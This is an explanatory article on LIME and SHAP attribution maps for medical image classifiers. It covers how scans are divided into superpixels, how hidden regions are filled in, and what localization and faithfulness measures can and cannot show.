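# LIME Superpixel Explanations and SHAP Attributions for Medical Image Classifiers

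## Attribution maps for medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier takes in a scan and outputs a score for each disease or finding it covers. An attribution map is an overlay on the scan that shows how much each part of the image raised or lowered one of those scores. Most of these classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why one patient's radiograph scored high and another's low. Attribution maps are the usual response to that problem, and LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for making them.

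### From a radiograph to a score

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a common type of network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The network receives a radiograph as a grid of 320 by 320 gray values and returns 14 numbers, one of them for effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The training labels came from the text of radiologists' reports. They show whether a finding is present but not where it is, so nothing in the training ties the effusion number to the part of the chest where fluid collects.

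The raw number is a logit, which can be any real number. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit $z$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.50, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of 6 becomes 0.998. Either number can serve as the classifier score, the quantity that an attribution map explains, but the choice affects how important a region appears. Suppose hiding one region lowers the logit by 2. The region looks decisive if the logit was 2, because the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.50, but trivial if the logit was 6, because the probability only drops from 0.998 to 0.982.

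"Probability" is also a slightly misleading name, because the number need not be the patient's chance of having the disease. Effusions are fairly rare in the NIH collection, so Chapagai and colleagues weighted each radiograph with an effusion 7.4 times as heavily in training as one without. A network that fitted those weighted data perfectly would output 0.50 for a patient whose real chance of effusion was about 12%. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes a free library of chest radiograph classifiers that instead rescales its outputs so that 0.5 falls on the best cutoff for each finding. If that cutoff was 0.1, a raw output of 0.40 would become 0.67.

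A threshold converts a classifier's score into a yes or no, and it can fail even when the scores remain useful. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their network on radiographs from Stanford, it still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lung tissue) above most patients without it. But with the thresholds set on NIH data, it detected only 0.8% of the edema cases, down from 42.4%. An attribution map explains the score, not where the threshold should be.

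### Explaining one prediction

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation post hoc when a separate procedure produces it from an already trained classifier, and local when it concerns a single case. LIME and SHAP maps are both post hoc and local. A map of one patient's effusion score explains that score on that radiograph, and a region that mattered there may not matter on the next one.

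*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides random parts of an image, records the classifier's score for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. LIME works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs.

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from parts of the input. They showed that only one way of setting the contributions, the Shapley value from game theory, meets three conditions they considered desirable. They named these contributions SHAP values and also used the name SHAP for a family of methods for estimating them.

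Both methods need the image divided into parts. A radiograph of 102,400 pixels has too many to hide in every combination, and a single pixel means little to a radiologist. LIME therefore uses superpixels, groups of neighboring pixels that are usually similar in brightness or color. It keeps or hides each group as one unit. SHAP on medical images often uses superpixels too, as Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, though some versions use rectangles or single pixels.

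Hiding a region of an image means replacing its pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues grayed the superpixel out, Chapagai and colleagues set it to zero, and others use a blur or painted-in tissue. A classifier can respond to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original content.

Each part receives an attribution, a signed number that measures how much the part raised or lowered the score. An attribution of +0.30 on the lower left of the chest would mean that this region raised the effusion score, and −0.05 on the heart would mean that the heart lowered it a little. Published maps often omit negative attributions. Chapagai and colleagues, for instance, kept only positive attributions from LIME and SHAP. On such a map, a region that lowered the effusion score looks the same as a region that had no effect.

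Some studies of LIME and SHAP also run Grad-CAM for comparison. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it works without hiding any part of the image. A network's last convolutional layer produces small grids that record where each learned pattern occurs, and Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the logit would respond to a change in it. It then adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The result is often only 14 by 14 cells before stretching, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

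### How widely researchers use LIME and SHAP

Grad-CAM is the default explanation method in most of medical imaging. SHAP is usually less common, and LIME is rarer still. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies of radiological cancer imaging from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 relied on post hoc explanations, while only 21 relied on classifiers designed to be interpretable from the start. The balance between methods varied considerably with the type of scan. Narrower reviews give similar or more lopsided counts: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* and, for photographs of the mouth, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*.

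| Images | Review | Total counted | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, cancer | Fotopoulos and colleagues | 139 studies | 29 | 50 |
| MRI, cancer | Fotopoulos and colleagues | 104 studies | 30 | 22 |
| Mammography | Fotopoulos and colleagues | 46 studies | 19 | 3 |
| 3D scans | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* | 32 studies | 21 (with variants) | 2 |
| Dental images | *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 76 uses of a method | 36 | 6 |
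| Photographs of the mouth | *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 127 studies | 31 | 3 |

The figure of 50 in the CT row overstates how many researchers made SHAP maps of CT scans. Much of the SHAP work in cancer imaging ranks entries in a table of measurements, such as a tumor's texture statistics or the patient's clinical data, rather than coloring an image.

Fotopoulos and colleagues put only three studies in the local explanations category, which includes LIME, though some of the 13 studies that combined several methods also used it. One of the 127 studies in the mouth photograph review used LIME. LIME and SHAP are more common in brain tumor research. According to *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, they spread more slowly there than Grad-CAM did, but researchers now routinely run them alongside it.

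### Four claims a reader may draw from a colored region

Suppose a radiologist sees an effusion score of 0.88 and a map with the lower left of the chest in red. There are at least four things to conclude from the red:

1. The classifier's score depends on that region.
2. The disease is there.
3. The prediction is right.
4. The classifier reasons as a doctor would.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another. But any of them can hold while another fails.

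A score can depend on a region that has no disease in it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this problem with animal photographs. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. LIME's map of one misclassified husky correctly marked the snow as the region the score depended on.

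Snow is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the thing the label names. On a radiograph, the shortcut might be a marker that one hospital prints in the corner, if that hospital sends sicker patients. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) found that chest radiograph classifiers still performed well on images with the clinically relevant region masked out. The classifiers even did better on those images than on images that showed only that region.

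The reverse also happens, when the red region contains the disease but provides no information about the classifier. In the NIH radiographs, the hottest point of Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. But an enlarged heart fills the middle of the chest, so a red blob painted on the same central spot of every radiograph, with no classifier involved, would also land on the heart most of the time. For thickening of the pleura, the thin lining around the lung, the same network's rate on radiographs from Hanoi was 5.3%.

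A classifier can make a correct prediction while its attribution map highlights the wrong region. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and examined findings it had correctly flagged in the Stanford radiographs. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 15.1% of these findings. The researchers consider Grad-CAM a weak method for this type of network, so the maps may well be at fault rather than the classifier, but a reader can't tell which from a single scan and its map.

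A classifier can make a mistake for a reason that a person would find sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's Inception network on a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. The network assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar", and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard, which the two instruments share. They argue that such an explanation should increase trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong. That may be fair for the classifier in general, but it is not much use to a patient whose scan was misclassified. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, and most of the false alarms had maps about as anatomically sensible as those of the correct findings.

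The claim about reasoning is the hardest to support because it can be false even when the other claims are true. For example, a patient might have an effusion, and the red superpixel might cover both the fluid and the end of a drainage tube. The score drops when LIME hides the superpixel, but the classifier may be responding only to the tube, which doctors inserted after making the diagnosis. Fayaz and colleagues note that attribution methods mark where the influential part of an image is but don't identify which color, texture or shape within it mattered.

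Some classifiers respond to a property of the whole image rather than to any particular region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose predictions can't be explained by the presence or absence of superpixels. A classifier that responded to the overall contrast of images from one hospital's X-ray machine would be a similar case.

### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

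Researchers test attribution maps for faithfulness and localization. Faithfulness is how well a map predicts what the classifier does when someone changes the marked regions. It tests whether the score depends on those regions, and measuring it requires a working classifier but no doctor. Localization is how well the map overlaps the region that experts marked as diseased. Measuring it requires only the map and the experts' outlines, so a blob painted over the diseased region could pass even if it had no connection to the classifier.

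An attribution map is plausible if it looks reasonable to an expert, regardless of what the classifier actually used. Plausibility is a poor test of whether the classifier reasons like a doctor, because the expert judges the map without seeing the computation behind it, but people tend to use it that way. Neither plausibility nor the other tests of attribution maps can establish whether a given prediction is right, which requires independent evidence about the patient, such as a biopsy.

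Innani and colleagues make much the same distinction for pathology slides. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A map that explains a high-grade prostate cancer prediction by highlighting the sieve-like glands that pathologists look for has high causability, whereas one that highlights the edge of the slide has low causability, even if the edge drove the prediction. They hold that a classifier can satisfy one criterion without the other and that clinical trust requires both.

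In practice, researchers have mostly checked explanations by asking experts for their opinion. Of the 371 cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, only 193 reported any check of their explanations. Of these, 104 relied on the judgment of experts or users and 10 used quantitative metrics, most of which measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. Work outside cancer imaging has the same gap. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a study of 12,446 kidney CT images that presented LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps together and suggested that they could improve clinicians' acceptance, but did not measure whether the maps were faithful to the classifier.

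## How a scan is divided into superpixels

The software divides the scan into superpixels before LIME hides any part of it. It usually does this from brightness, color and position alone, without running the classifier. Each superpixel has a single attribution, so an attribution map can't show anything smaller than a superpixel.

Suppose a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels has 64 superpixels, each about 40 pixels wide, and a lung nodule 10 pixels wide lies inside one of them. The classifier responds only to the nodule, and its score is 0.80 when the nodule is visible and 0.50 when it isn't. LIME then gives the superpixel an attribution of +0.30, which is correct. But the map colors all 1,600 pixels of the superpixel, so a reader can't tell which 100 of them belong to the nodule.

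Researchers often measure localization by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Here it is 100/1,600, or 0.06, and only different superpixels can raise it. For an IoU of 0.5, the superpixel around the nodule could cover at most 200 pixels, a width of about 14 pixels. With superpixels of that size, the radiograph would have 512 instead of 64, and LIME would need many more altered copies of the radiograph to estimate an attribution for each one reliably.

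### How the algorithms form superpixels

By default, LIME divides an image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift describes each pixel by five numbers, three for color and two for position. Pixels that are close together and similar in color form dense clusters in this five-dimensional space. Quickshift estimates the density around each pixel and links the pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, so that chains of links lead to local peaks in density. It then removes links longer than a set maximum, and each group of pixels that remains connected becomes a superpixel. A higher maximum or a wider kernel (the neighborhood over which quickshift estimates density) produces fewer and larger superpixels. A ratio parameter sets how much color counts relative to position. But Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on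 Explanations in LIME* that no parameter directly controls the number or size of the superpixels.

SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, does let the user ask for a number of superpixels, $k$. It places $k$ centers on a regular grid. For an image of $N$ pixels the spacing between centers is $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, which comes to 40 for 64 superpixels on the radiograph above. SLIC nudges each center away from edges and assigns every pixel to the nearby center with the smallest distance

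$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in color and $d_s$ the distance in pixels. Each center then moves to the average color and position of its pixels, and SLIC repeats the assignment until the centers settle. The parameter $m$, called compactness, controls the shape. Take a pixel 20 pixels from a center, with a color difference of 5. With $m = 10$, color and position contribute equally and $D$ is about 7. With $m = 80$, $D$ is about 40 and almost all of it comes from position, so the superpixels turn out nearly square whatever the image contains.

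Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and links neighboring pixels. The weight $w$ of a link is the difference in brightness or color between its two pixels. The algorithm goes through the links from weakest to strongest, and merges the regions $A$ and $B$ at the two ends of a link if

$$w \le \min\left(\mathrm{Int}(A) + \frac{s}{|A|},\ \mathrm{Int}(B) + \frac{s}{|B|}\right)$$

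$\mathrm{Int}(A)$ is the largest difference the algorithm has already accepted inside $A$, $|A|$ is the number of pixels in $A$, and $s$ is a parameter called scale. With a scale of 100, the algorithm allows an extra difference of 10 gray levels for a region of 10 pixels, but only 0.1 for a region of 1,000 pixels. A larger scale therefore gives larger superpixels. The algorithm merges leftover fragments smaller than the minimum size parameter into their neighbors. It does not control the shape of the superpixels, and their sizes vary widely.

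Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges and uniform areas are valleys. Water rises from starting points called markers, and each pixel joins the pool that reaches it first. The superpixel boundaries tend to fall on the ridges, where pools meet. The "compact" version adds a penalty for distance from the marker, which keeps the superpixels similar in size. The user chooses the number of markers and the strength of the penalty.

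The simplest alternative is a fixed grid, which does not depend on the image's content and has only one setting, the number of cells. The cells are in the same positions on every scan, so maps are easy to compare between patients, but the grid lines cut through organs and lesions.

### Why scans are harder to divide than photographs

Superpixel algorithms were developed for ordinary photographs, where a dog and the lawn behind it usually differ in color and meet at a sharp edge. A radiograph has only one brightness value per pixel. Software can copy that value into three color channels so that quickshift will run, but the copies add no information, and two tissues of equal brightness remain indistinguishable.

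Small lesions tend to end up in the same superpixel as the tissue around them. In SLIC, if all the nearby centers lie in lung tissue, a nodule pixel differs in brightness from each of them by about the same amount. Brightness therefore has little effect on the distance comparison, and SLIC assigns the pixel to the nearest center, along with the lung around it. Later rounds don't help much, because 100 nodule pixels barely change the average of a 1,600-pixel superpixel. Compact watershed has a similar problem, because a nodule that contains no marker can't become a superpixel.

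Soft borders and noise make the problem worse. A mass might be 30 gray levels brighter than the lung, with a border that fades over 10 pixels, so the brightness changes by only 3 levels from one pixel to the next. If noise makes neighboring lung pixels differ by 5 levels, Felzenszwalb's algorithm can't merge the lung into one region without also merging across the smaller steps at the border, which puts the mass and the healthy lung in the same superpixel.

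*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows examples of such failures on photographs of skin lesions. On a lesion of varying color, LIME's superpixels joined parts of the lesion to healthy skin. On another, the superpixels followed the lesion's sharp border well but divided the lesion, the most important part of the image, into only two parts, while dividing the skin around it much more finely.

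Superpixels that are too large can make healthy tissue appear to support a diagnosis. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built a tool for trying out LIME settings on brain MRI. In a scenario they use as an illustration, each superpixel covered a large part of the brain, which led LIME to mark most of the scan as evidence of a tumor. They do not measure how often this happens.

The best measurement of how a small region can be lost when it is merged into a larger one comes from outside medicine. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier of scanned office documents, which are grayscale like radiographs. Such classifiers often rely on a printed identification code instead of the document's layout. The researchers used LIME to explain the classifier's predictions for 60 documents, once with SLIC superpixels and once with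 boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. With the boxes, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 documents. With SLIC, it ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, because SLIC had merged the code with the blank paper around it. LIME could miss a hospital's marker in the corner of a radiograph for the same reason.

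Telnoff and colleagues also repeated LIME on the same document with different random copies and compared the rankings of the regions. The average rank correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.98 for a grid of 4 by 4 cells. Part of the grid's advantage comes from having only 16 regions to rank. When the researchers combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, the rankings became less stable again.

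### Comparisons of the algorithms on medical images

Schallner and colleagues tested four superpixel algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to recognize malaria, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. It also detected the infection in 85 of 100 infected cells that each contained a single visible sign of the parasite. For those 85 cells, the researchers compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as most relevant. They adjusted each algorithm's parameters to maximize the average IoU, and also ran quickshift with its default settings.

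Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*. They trained a classifier on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest radiographs, and ran LIME on VinDr-CXR, a separate collection in which radiologists drew boxes around the findings. They searched for good segmentation parameters on 50 images and scored the results on 2,000.

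They preferred Jensen–Shannon divergence to IoU. To calculate it, one rescales the radiologists' mask and LIME's mask so that the values in each add up to 1. Call the results $P$ and $Q$, and their average $M$. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks that don't overlap. For the 10-pixel nodule in the 40-pixel superpixel, it is 0.83.

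| Algorithm | IoU on malaria cells, higher is better (Schallner and colleagues) | Divergence on chest radiographs for the top prediction, lower is better (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default | 0.52 | 0.619 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.607 |
| Felzenszwalb, default | not reported | 0.565 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.86 | 0.559 |
| SLIC, default | not reported | 0.576 |
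| SLIC, tuned | 0.96 | 0.558 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.98 | not tested |

Default quickshift came last in both studies, but in the malaria study it was the only algorithm without tuned parameters, and tuning brought it above Felzenszwalb. The top scores are also hard to believe. An average IoU of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.006, would mean that a single superpixel matched the hand-marked area almost pixel for pixel on nearly every image. The calculation may have counted shared background as agreement. If the parasite covered 2% of an image and a superpixel covering 1% missed it entirely, the two masks would still agree on 97% of the pixels. Such a score would favor algorithms with small superpixels, and Schallner and colleagues describe compact watershed's superpixels as very small and even. They caution that compact watershed might do worse where the relevant areas are large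 and uneven.

The chest radiograph results are more believable, but the differences are much smaller. The best and worst settings are only 0.06 apart, and none came near a close match. The best-scoring version of SLIC also had odd settings, with 50 superpixels, a compactness of 80 and a preliminary blur with a width parameter (sigma) of 20 pixels. That blur reduces the contrast at the center of a 10-pixel nodule to about 4% of its original value, and the high compactness pushes the superpixels toward squares, so the best segmentation in the study was probably close to a plain grid.

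The divergence compares masks pixel by pixel, so any two masks that don't overlap get the maximum value, however close together they are. It therefore can't rate a near miss above a distant one, although Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar chose it partly because they expected it to.

A more basic problem is that both studies tuned the superpixels to match the regions experts had marked. That improves localization but assumes that the classifier uses the same evidence as the experts. If the classifier responds to a drainage tube instead, superpixels shaped to fit the disease may make the tube harder to find.

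Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, compared quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb by eye, using explanations of two networks that detect tumor tissue in 96-by-96-pixel patches of lymph node slides. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the parameters until all three algorithms produced the same number of superpixels for a patch, usually between 20 and 40. The explanations mostly marked the same areas as important, but the size of the attributions varied more, and SLIC's tended to be the lowest. In patches of nearly uniform tumor tissue, Felzenszwalb sometimes put most of the tumor into one giant superpixel with an attribution above 0.95. This high value partly reflects the superpixel's size, because hiding it hides most of the patch.

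The same researchers proposed squaregrid, which runs LIME on seven grids, from 9 squares up to 576, and adds the maps together. The finest grid contributed almost nothing, because hiding one of its 4-by-4-pixel squares barely changed the score. But the combined map often resembled those from the superpixel algorithms, and squaregrid has no parameters to tune for each image. The researchers judged this resemblance by inspecting about 40 patches and did not measure it numerically.

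In a follow-up, *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020) tuned Felzenszwalb's algorithm without using the pathologists' outlines. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings so far, to search for superpixels that met three goals: the surrogate fit the classifier's scores well, the top superpixel had a large attribution, and that superpixel was small. The third goal rules out the trivial solution of a single superpixel covering the whole patch. On seven of the eight patches, the most strongly marked area fell inside the pathologists' outline. However, each run took six to eight hours, and the goals favor maps with one small, decisive region even when the classifier's evidence is spread across the whole patch.

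### Regions from people, foundation models and anatomy

A doctor can draw the regions instead of tuning an algorithm. The LIMEcraft tool of Hryniewska and colleagues lets the user outline an area or upload a mask. It then divides the inside and the outside separately, using k-means clustering (the method behind SLIC), so no superpixel crosses the outline. The user chooses how many superpixels to make on each side. If a radiologist has outlined a lung nodule, the user can test directly whether the classifier's score depends on that nodule, however small it is.

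The evidence for LIMEcraft's benefits is thin. Twenty people preferred it to LIME, but they tried it on five non-medical photographs. In a test on ten images of handwritten digits, its maps changed less than LIME's when the researchers added strong noise, partly because noise doesn't move a hand-drawn outline. The method also depends on what the user expects to matter, and Hryniewska and colleagues warn that someone who overlooks a lesion won't outline it. If an expert does outline the lesion, a map that highlights that region will fit the expert's marks perfectly, so good localization is almost automatic.

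Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses, can outline objects without a person's help. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's usual segmentation algorithms with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, and called the result DSEG-LIME. Segment Anything often outlines both an object and its parts, such as a car and its doors. DSEG-LIME arranges these outlines in a tree and first calculates attributions for the largest objects. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important objects into their parts and runs LIME again.

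On 100 everyday photographs, hiding the regions that DSEG-LIME highlighted changed the classifier's answer in 72 cases, compared with 33 to 44 for the four standard algorithms. DSEG-LIME's regions were slightly larger, which may explain some of the gap. It had no clear advantage when the classifier received only the highlighted regions. The answer then stayed the same in 77 cases, compared with 79 for compact watershed. In a separate test, 87 people gave DSEG-LIME's maps an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, against 2.0 for quickshift, but such ratings measure how plausible the maps seem to people.

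DSEG-LIME assumes that the important parts of an image are recognizable objects, which suits dogs and guitars better than a faint haze in one lung. It also discarded any segment smaller than 500 pixels, the area of a circle about 25 pixels across. That setting would exclude the 10-pixel nodule. Even a larger nodule might first appear only as part of a lung. It would then get its own attribution only if the lung ranked highly in the first round and the user asked for a second. The user can lower the size limit, but Knab and colleagues intend the method for images that don't require specialist knowledge. They warn that traditional algorithms may work better where such knowledge is crucial.

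Anatomy offers units that doctors already use. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tried this on CT scans with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the results from partly hidden images. The network they explained outlines the lymph nodes and spleen rather than classifying the scan, but dividing a scan for a classifier raises the same issues. They compared three kinds of unit on eight scans:

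- whole organs, which a program called TotalSegmentator outlined automatically
- regular blocks of roughly equal size, the 3D counterpart of a grid
- hybrid units, made by splitting the blocks wherever they crossed an organ's boundary

Using whole organs as superpixels gave only about nine units per explanation, so 1,000 partly hidden scans were enough and the calculation took about an hour. The other two kinds of superpixel gave several hundred units, required 2,000 partly hidden scans and took two to two and a half hours.

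To test faithfulness, the researchers hid the units from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking. When the score was how well the network's new outline matched its original one, regular blocks did best with 0.84, followed by hybrid units with 0.70 and whole organs with 0.59. Brioso and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because a regular block can cover the lymph nodes that the network is supposed to outline, and hiding those ruins the outline. When the score instead measured areas that the network had added by mistake, hybrid units did best with 0.67, and regular blocks did worst with 0.48.

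Whole organs make a map easy to read, but they are much too coarse for a small lesion. A tumor in the liver would share one attribution with the rest of the liver. Hybrid units can separate the tumor's surroundings from other parts of the liver, but their internal boundaries still don't follow the tumor's edge. Both kinds of unit also depend on TotalSegmentator outlining the organs correctly. Neither treats the background as a unit, so KernelSHAP never hides it, and the maps could not reveal whether the network relied on something outside the labeled organs, such as the scanner table.

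## How regions are hidden from the classifier

A classifier can't run on an image with a region missing. LIME, KernelSHAP and the Partition explainer (a version of SHAP that splits an image into smaller and smaller rectangles) therefore replace the region with something else and use the classifier's score for the altered image.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write this step as a formula. Let $\xi$ be the original image and $r$ a replacement image of the same size. Let $z_j$ be 1 if region $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A pixel $u$ in region $j$ of the altered copy then has the value

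$$x_u = z_j\,\xi_u + (1 - z_j)\,r_u$$

An attribution of +0.30 therefore means that the score tends to be about 0.30 higher when the region keeps its original pixels than when it has the pixels of $r$. A different $r$ can give a different attribution for the same scan and classifier.

### The options and the package defaults

By default, the lime package fills each hidden superpixel with its own mean color, but the user can choose one fixed color for all of them. The default differs from the gray fill in Ribeiro and colleagues' original paper, so two studies that report using LIME may have hidden regions differently.

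The shap package has no default way to hide image regions. According to its documentation, the user must supply an array of pixel values, a blur of a chosen size, or the name of one of two inpainting algorithms. The package's worked example uses inpainting with the Partition explainer. For KernelSHAP on superpixels, users write the code that turns a coalition (the set of regions left visible) into an image, so they can hide the other regions however they choose.

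Setting a region to zero does not always make it black. Many classifiers subtract the average brightness of the training images before the first layer, and a region set to zero after that step becomes an average gray. TorchXRayVision scales pixels to run from −1024 to 1024, so zero is a mid-gray. If a paper reports only that regions were set to zero, readers can't tell what color they were.

One way to hide a region is to fill it with a constant gray, usually the average color of the training images. A gray patch is unobtrusive in many photographs, but over a dark lung on a radiograph it can look like an abnormal opacity.

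**The region's mean color.** This removes texture and keeps the region's overall brightness and often its outline.

**Blurring** replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. With a window of 64 by 64 pixels, a nodule 10 pixels wide keeps about 2% of its contrast, because its 100 pixels are averaged with nearly 4,000 others, but the middle of an effusion 150 pixels wide hardly changes.

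The classical inpainting algorithms in shap fill a hidden region using the pixels around it. One of them, Telea's algorithm, works inward from the region's edge and fills each missing pixel with an average of nearby pixels that are already known.

**Generated tissue.** A neural network trained to complete images can supply more realistic content, including texture.

To hide a region, the software can replace it with the same region from other patients' scans, called reference images, and average the classifier's scores. The edges of the ribs may not line up, and using 50 reference images takes 50 times as many classifier runs as using one. Gradient-based SHAP also relies on reference images but uses them differently.

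### What black means on a scan

Black is a popular replacement because it seems to stand for nothing. On a medical image it usually stands for something in particular.

CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, on a scale where air is −1000 and water is 0. To display soft tissue, software commonly maps the range from −160 to 240 onto black through white. A black patch in the liver then looks like gas. Setting the patch to zero in the unscaled CT values would instead give it the density of water, so it could resemble a cyst.

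Black areas on a radiograph are where little tissue blocked the X-rays, so blacking out an effusion replaces the white fluid with something that looks like air. A classifier that scores several findings might then lower its score for effusion and raise it for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Some radiograph files store brightness in reverse, so a stored zero displays as white.

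Stained pathology slides have a white background because light passes through bare glass, while the usual stains color tissue pink and purple. A large black square covering a region doesn't look like any tissue, though it might look like a pathologist's ink mark. White is more natural but not neutral, because fat and the hollow centers of glands also look white.

### When the replacement resembles the original

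Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's attributions approach as the number of altered copies grows. In the simplest case, where every copy counts equally, the attribution of region $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the score on an altered copy and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the copies. LIME leaves each region visible in half of them, so this equals the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. If the replacement is identical to the original, the two averages are equal and the attribution is zero, however much the classifier depends on the region.

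Suppose one superpixel covers an effusion with a nearly uniform brightness of 200. Filling the superpixel with its own mean barely changes the image, so the classifier's score stays at 0.88 and the attribution is about zero. Filling it with 60, the brightness of the lung above, might lower the score to 0.40 and give an attribution of +0.48. Superpixel algorithms make this error more likely because they group similar pixels, which a mean fill changes least. The same error may also explain low LIME weights on uniform patches of tumor.

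In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves searched 5,500 everyday photographs for this failure, in which the mean-color version resembles the original. Chaves added 300 more candidates by computer and ended up with 12 clear failures. In one, a single superpixel contained a tarantula. The superpixel's mean color was nearly black, like the tarantula, so a spider-shaped patch remained and "tarantula" stayed among the classifier's top five answers. When Chaves instead filled the superpixel with the average color of its neighbors, no kind of spider was left in the top five.

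The best simple rule filled each hidden superpixel with the median of its neighbors' mean colors. Chaves judged by eye that it gave good explanations for 11 of the 12 pictures. This is weak evidence that the rule is better in general, since Chaves chose pictures on which the default had failed. But the choice of rule also affects the explanations of ordinary pictures. On 500 of them, the top five superpixels under the two rules had an average overlap (shared superpixels divided by all superpixels in either list) of slightly over 0.4, compared with 0.04 for random lists.

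The neighbor rule would suit a nodule surrounded by healthy lung but would fail in the middle of a large effusion, where all the neighboring superpixels are also fluid. Blur and inpainting have the same weakness.

Blurring can leave much of the information a classifier uses, even in photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, hid the bird in each of 1,000 pictures. The classifier recognized 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the pictures when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was filled with gray, 8.9% when it was replaced by a neural inpainter and 4.4% when it was replaced with random noise. Some of the remaining correct answers may have come from the background or the bird's outline. Noise reduced recognition the most but looked the least natural, so a large drop in recognition does not prove that a replacement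 is good.

### When the replacement looks like nothing in training

Agarwal and Nguyen give an example of the opposite error. Given a photograph of a freight car, a classifier assigned the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Graying out part of the car lowered this to 0.391, while graying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. It is more likely that the patchwork of gray shapes confused the classifier than that the background mattered more than the car.

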